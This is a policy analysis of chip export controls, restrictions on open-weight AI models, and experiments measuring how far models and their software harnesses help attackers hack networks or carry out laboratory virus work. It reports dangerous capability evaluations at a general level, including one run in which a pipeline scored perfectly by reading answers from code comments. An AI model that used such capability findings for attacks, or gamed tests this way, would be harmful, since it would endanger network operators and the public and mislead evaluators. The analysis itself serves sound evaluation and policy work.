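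Chinese companies have also obtained chips that the controls banned. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range runs from enough chips for a few research teams to enough for a leading developer and much of its competition. Because it is so wide, nobody can say how much computing power the controls kept from Chinese companies, or therefore how long they delayed those companies.

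A company can avoid smuggling chips by renting them abroad, as Chinese developers have done with Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the licence applies to the chips, officials do not have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export.

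The best evidence that this might matter comes from Moonshot, one of the companies affected. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. The report is second-hand, and Moonshot could have reasons to overstate the effect, to keep its supply, or to understate it, to attract investors. If the report is accurate, Moonshot's expectation is hard to reconcile with the claim that chip controls make no difference.

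Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of leading open models and each major release arrived 64 days behind the closed frontier. With six months between releases, the best open model would be about two months behind at launch and eight months behind just before its replacement, or five months on average. With a year between releases, the average would be about eight months, and the chip rule would have caused the extra three. In reality, other developers would fill some of the gap, unless they lost their rented computers too.

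There is no evidence yet of the rule's effect. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before the rule took effect, and data centres may still be waiting for decisions on licence applications. The effect should appear first in the dates of the next major Chinese releases. If those releases come later than expected while closed models keep improving at the same rate, that will support the case for the controls. But Chinese companies could also delay releases because they want to sell more and give away less, or because Beijing has discouraged some chip purchases.

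### What a government can still control after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees with the critics that a developer loses control once it has published a model's weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that many people need and only a few can supply, so published weights, which anyone can copy, don't qualify.

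Chips are the clearest candidate for controls. Someone who has the weights of Kimi K3 still needs about ten powerful processors to run one copy, and many more to attack thousands of targets at once or serve a whole army. Chip controls would not keep the model from a gang that needs only a few processors, but they could limit how much a state does with it. They would also slow the training of the next open model, which is the only way left to delay capabilities that no open model has yet.

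Companies that rent out computers or run open models for customers could also check who their customers are and watch for attacks, much as the providers of closed models do. These checks would miss attackers who have their own machines, but might catch those with fewer resources. Many of these companies are outside the United States, so the checks would need other governments' help to work for long.

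A provider of closed models can try to keep its answers from rivals that would distil them. This wouldn't affect answers a rival already has, but it could still be worth doing if distillation saves the rival several months, because it would delay attackers everywhere who were waiting for the rival's open model. Honest customers would bear the burden of proving who they are.

In 2026 some American officials suggested imposing export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, Tech Policy Press reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and declined it. A ban would have come at a much worse point, after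 people had already downloaded the models. American firms would have obeyed it and deleted their copies, while foreign spies and criminals kept theirs. The objection that controls stop only law-abiding users therefore applies more to such a ban than to most controls on closed models.

The most effective time to act is before a model is published. Z.ai's two-week pause is a small example, and China's draft rule would make companies apply for an automatic licence before publishing the largest models. For now, the decision to publish is mainly up to a few Chinese companies and their government. Washington can only influence that decision, by controlling chips and access to American models or by negotiating.

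## Experiments on how much the model itself matters

Delaying an attacker's access to a model prevents harm only if the model is what the attacker lacks. Someone who also lacks skill, equipment or any wish to attack will do no more harm when the weights become available. A highly skilled attacker may get the same result earlier from a weaker model. To find out which factors matter, researchers have varied the model, the software around it, or the person using it, one at a time.

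The software matters because a model by itself only produces text. To search a program for flaws or move through a network, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tasks and runs the commands it writes. The hacking frameworks in the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks are harnesses.

### A very small model and nine planted flaws

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, kept the model the same and changed the software around it. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and runs on an ordinary laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines containing nine deliberate security flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code that looks suspicious. Their full pipeline combined several copies of the model with conventional tools: pattern searches, test inputs the researchers had prepared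 by hand, and a detector for memory misuse. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

Then they took out the hand-built parts, so the model had to crash the program with its own inputs or cite the faulty line of code. It triggered none of the nine flaws. It cited the right line for two of them, but named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that the ability to find flaws belongs to the whole system, and that an evaluator who reports nine out of nine as the model's score credits the model with work done by other components. They call restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient, because a government that looks only at the model misses what a skilled builder can add. They want whoever combines a model with a harness to assess what the combination can do. They accept that attackers would ignore this duty, and that is one reason they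 still favour restricting models.

The experiment mainly shows that simple flaws can be found without a capable model. Conventional components accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and the only one credited to the model duplicated something another component had already found. Because the model contributed almost nothing, the result does not show that a good harness turns a tiny model into a capable hacker. Access controls on frontier models would not delay someone who needs only simple flaws.

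The test also used a single program, and the researchers revised their pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100 per cent because it read the answers from comments in the code. Riegler and colleagues agree that the perfect score does not generalise to other software. They rely instead on the gap between the two set-ups, which no amount of tuning would have closed for the unaided model. But they did not try a larger model, so a frontier model might have found all nine flaws without the hand-built parts. They therefore do not claim that systems matter more than models.

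### Who can build the pipeline?

Supporters of restrictions could answer that hardly anyone can build such a pipeline. This one took months of design, knowledge of how software fails, and enough care to notice that the comments revealed the answers. On this view, the typical attacker has no substitute for a frontier model, so withholding the model works.

Riegler and colleagues raise this objection and accept it for the typical attacker. But they reply that policy on offensive AI targets state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who have the necessary skill. They add that once someone publishes a harness, others can use it without that skill, and they plan to publish their own.

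The reply is convincing about states, but its claim about criminals is only asserted, although the NCSC's finding that attackers were using widely available frameworks supports the point about publication. The reply also leaves out marginal actors, as the critics' argument usually does.

They also accept that restrictions gain some time, but think it is less than supporters suppose. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step simulated network attack that British testers later gave Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. By the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten, and had scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Riegler and colleagues describe this as a capability that had already spread, but it had spread to another closed American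 model, whose provider could filter requests and close accounts. Kimi K3, an open model, did not complete the attack until July, so an attacker who wanted to avoid any provider's supervision apparently had to wait about three months.

Another of their arguments supports restriction. A developer can measure only what its own prompts and tools get out of a model, so someone with better ones may get more. If nobody can tell before release how dangerous a model might become, withholding it for a while is a reasonable precaution. This applies most to weights, which a developer cannot recall once they are released.

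### Harnesses for stronger models

Two other experiments suggest that the harness also matters for models much larger than Riegler's. In work on a system called AgentFlow, which Riegler and colleagues cite, the same model passed between about 20 and 80 per cent of 89 computing tasks, depending on the harness. In the same work, a program searched automatically for better harnesses around an open-weight model. The resulting system found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten.

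That search used 192 processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, it would cost roughly $65,000. A state or a successful extortion gang could pay that, but an amateur probably could not.

Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had nine American and nine Chinese models try to break into a defended company network without supporting software (a harness). Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. When Booz Allen then gave a harness to the model it had ranked 15th, that model matched Mythos.

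Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes from this that the unit of risk is increasingly the full system, including the harness and tools. The firm sells cybersecurity services and urges more spending on them, so it has an interest in an alarming result. Mythos had also already completed the attack unaided, so the comparison couldn't show any further advantage it might have, and a model that caught up with it on this network might still fall behind on a harder one.

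### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) used such a network and changed the model instead of the software. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with the NCSC, and it is much more secure than the network in the 32-step attack. It had passed a review of its security design and contained no intentional way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

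GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

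The test conditions favoured the models: the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models some access they should not have had. The results therefore do not measure what a customer could do to a real company with the public version. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access, in which case the mistake cannot explain the difference between the models, but it may partly explain why the newer models succeeded every time.

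For an attacker who relies entirely on the model, the difference was between never getting in and always getting in. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 only in June, so even a few months' delay could matter a great deal to such an attacker. The institute's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 a week later adds to this, since neither model completed the institute's hardest network. In early December, access controls and safeguards on the newest OpenAI models were still denying attackers a capability that the best open model did not offer.

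The newest model probably adds less for a skilled attacker. Booz Allen's result suggests that an expert using GPT-5.6 Sol with a better harness might close some of the gap, but the institute did not test this. The newest model also adds less against badly defended companies, which older models can already break into.

A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a smaller improvement. The figures below are success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out a whole attack and recover from failures along the way.

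| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The older model did worse on these tests but was still useful. The results are compatible with those from Zero Energy, because a break-in needs every stage to succeed, and a moderate improvement at each stage can make attacks that always failed succeed regularly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same on the easy, medium and hard challenges, which suggests that these labels are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for models. Neither model solved an elite challenge, so attackers using either one still needed human experts at that level.

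Defenders can also benefit from this ability. A company could use such a model to learn which routes an intruder might take through its network, for a median of $168 a run at the institute's costs. The NCSC responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Organisations that cannot get the model will find that reassessment harder.

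### Novices in a biology laboratory

A biological attack requires physical work as well as a computer. Many models do well on written tests. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The question for access controls is whether such a model lets an untrained person do the physical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions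 on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, in a laboratory the researchers had equipped.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

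So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that those models did not have a very large effect, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

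Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts averaged a 27 per cent success rate for novices with models and 12 per cent for those without. The respondents overestimated both what novices could do and how much a model would help them.

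One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked for another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step that needs a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29, or 41 per cent, completed the task.

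If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. But it suggests that both wrong advice and poor technique held participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

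Models helped novices a great deal with tasks on a computer, but much the same models helped only modestly, if at all, with practical work in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial conducted entirely on computers, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Accuracy rose about three and a half times; the headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) puts the sample at 57 novices. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which participants in the laboratory trial also used.

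By December 2026 the models in both trials were about a year and a half old. Open models trail closed ones by months, so anyone can probably now download a model as good as those, which means governments can no longer withhold the help the trials measured. A test of whether to restrict today's best model would have to compare it with the best model people can already get.

Reflection, an American AI company, attempted that comparison in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with the company's unreleased Beam model than with Kimi K3. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result, so it is weak evidence. But Kimi K3 was the right tool to give the control group, and Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

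### What each kind of actor lacks

In cybersecurity, access to the newest model matters most to people without hacking skills. The Astra models broke into a hardened network with nobody guiding them, so a low-skilled individual who obtained one without safeguards could do what previously took a team of experts. Organised criminals can combine a weaker model with a published harness, so a restriction probably matters to them mainly when they want to attack a well-defended target. States have their own hackers and can build their own harnesses, so a newer model mainly saves them labour and time. None of the experiments included a criminal group or a state team, so the judgements about both are inferences from what money and skill can replace.

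In biology, a restriction may matter most for a different group, people with some training but no expert colleagues. Complete novices in the trials were limited by skill and bad advice, even though the researchers gave them a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time. Outside a trial, they would also have to find the equipment and materials themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trials on novices were not designed to measure how much people with that training would gain.

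Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on novices lacking them. Yet in the 2025 trial, more than 90 per cent of participants in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even though the laboratory had everything they needed. However, they had only eight weeks. They might have succeeded within a year, and a determined group could spend that long.

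Professional biologists in a state programme, at the other extreme, already have training, equipment and colleagues to ask. The best available test of experts, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 of them, found no significant benefit from Claude 3, but that model is now far out of date.

None of the experiments measured whether people intended to cause harm. The volunteers had agreed to do harmless work, and very few people want to release a disease. A model that doubled a novice's chance of success would double the risk, but whether that risk is tiny depends on how many novices would try. Laboratory trials can't measure that number, though it matters as much as any test score.
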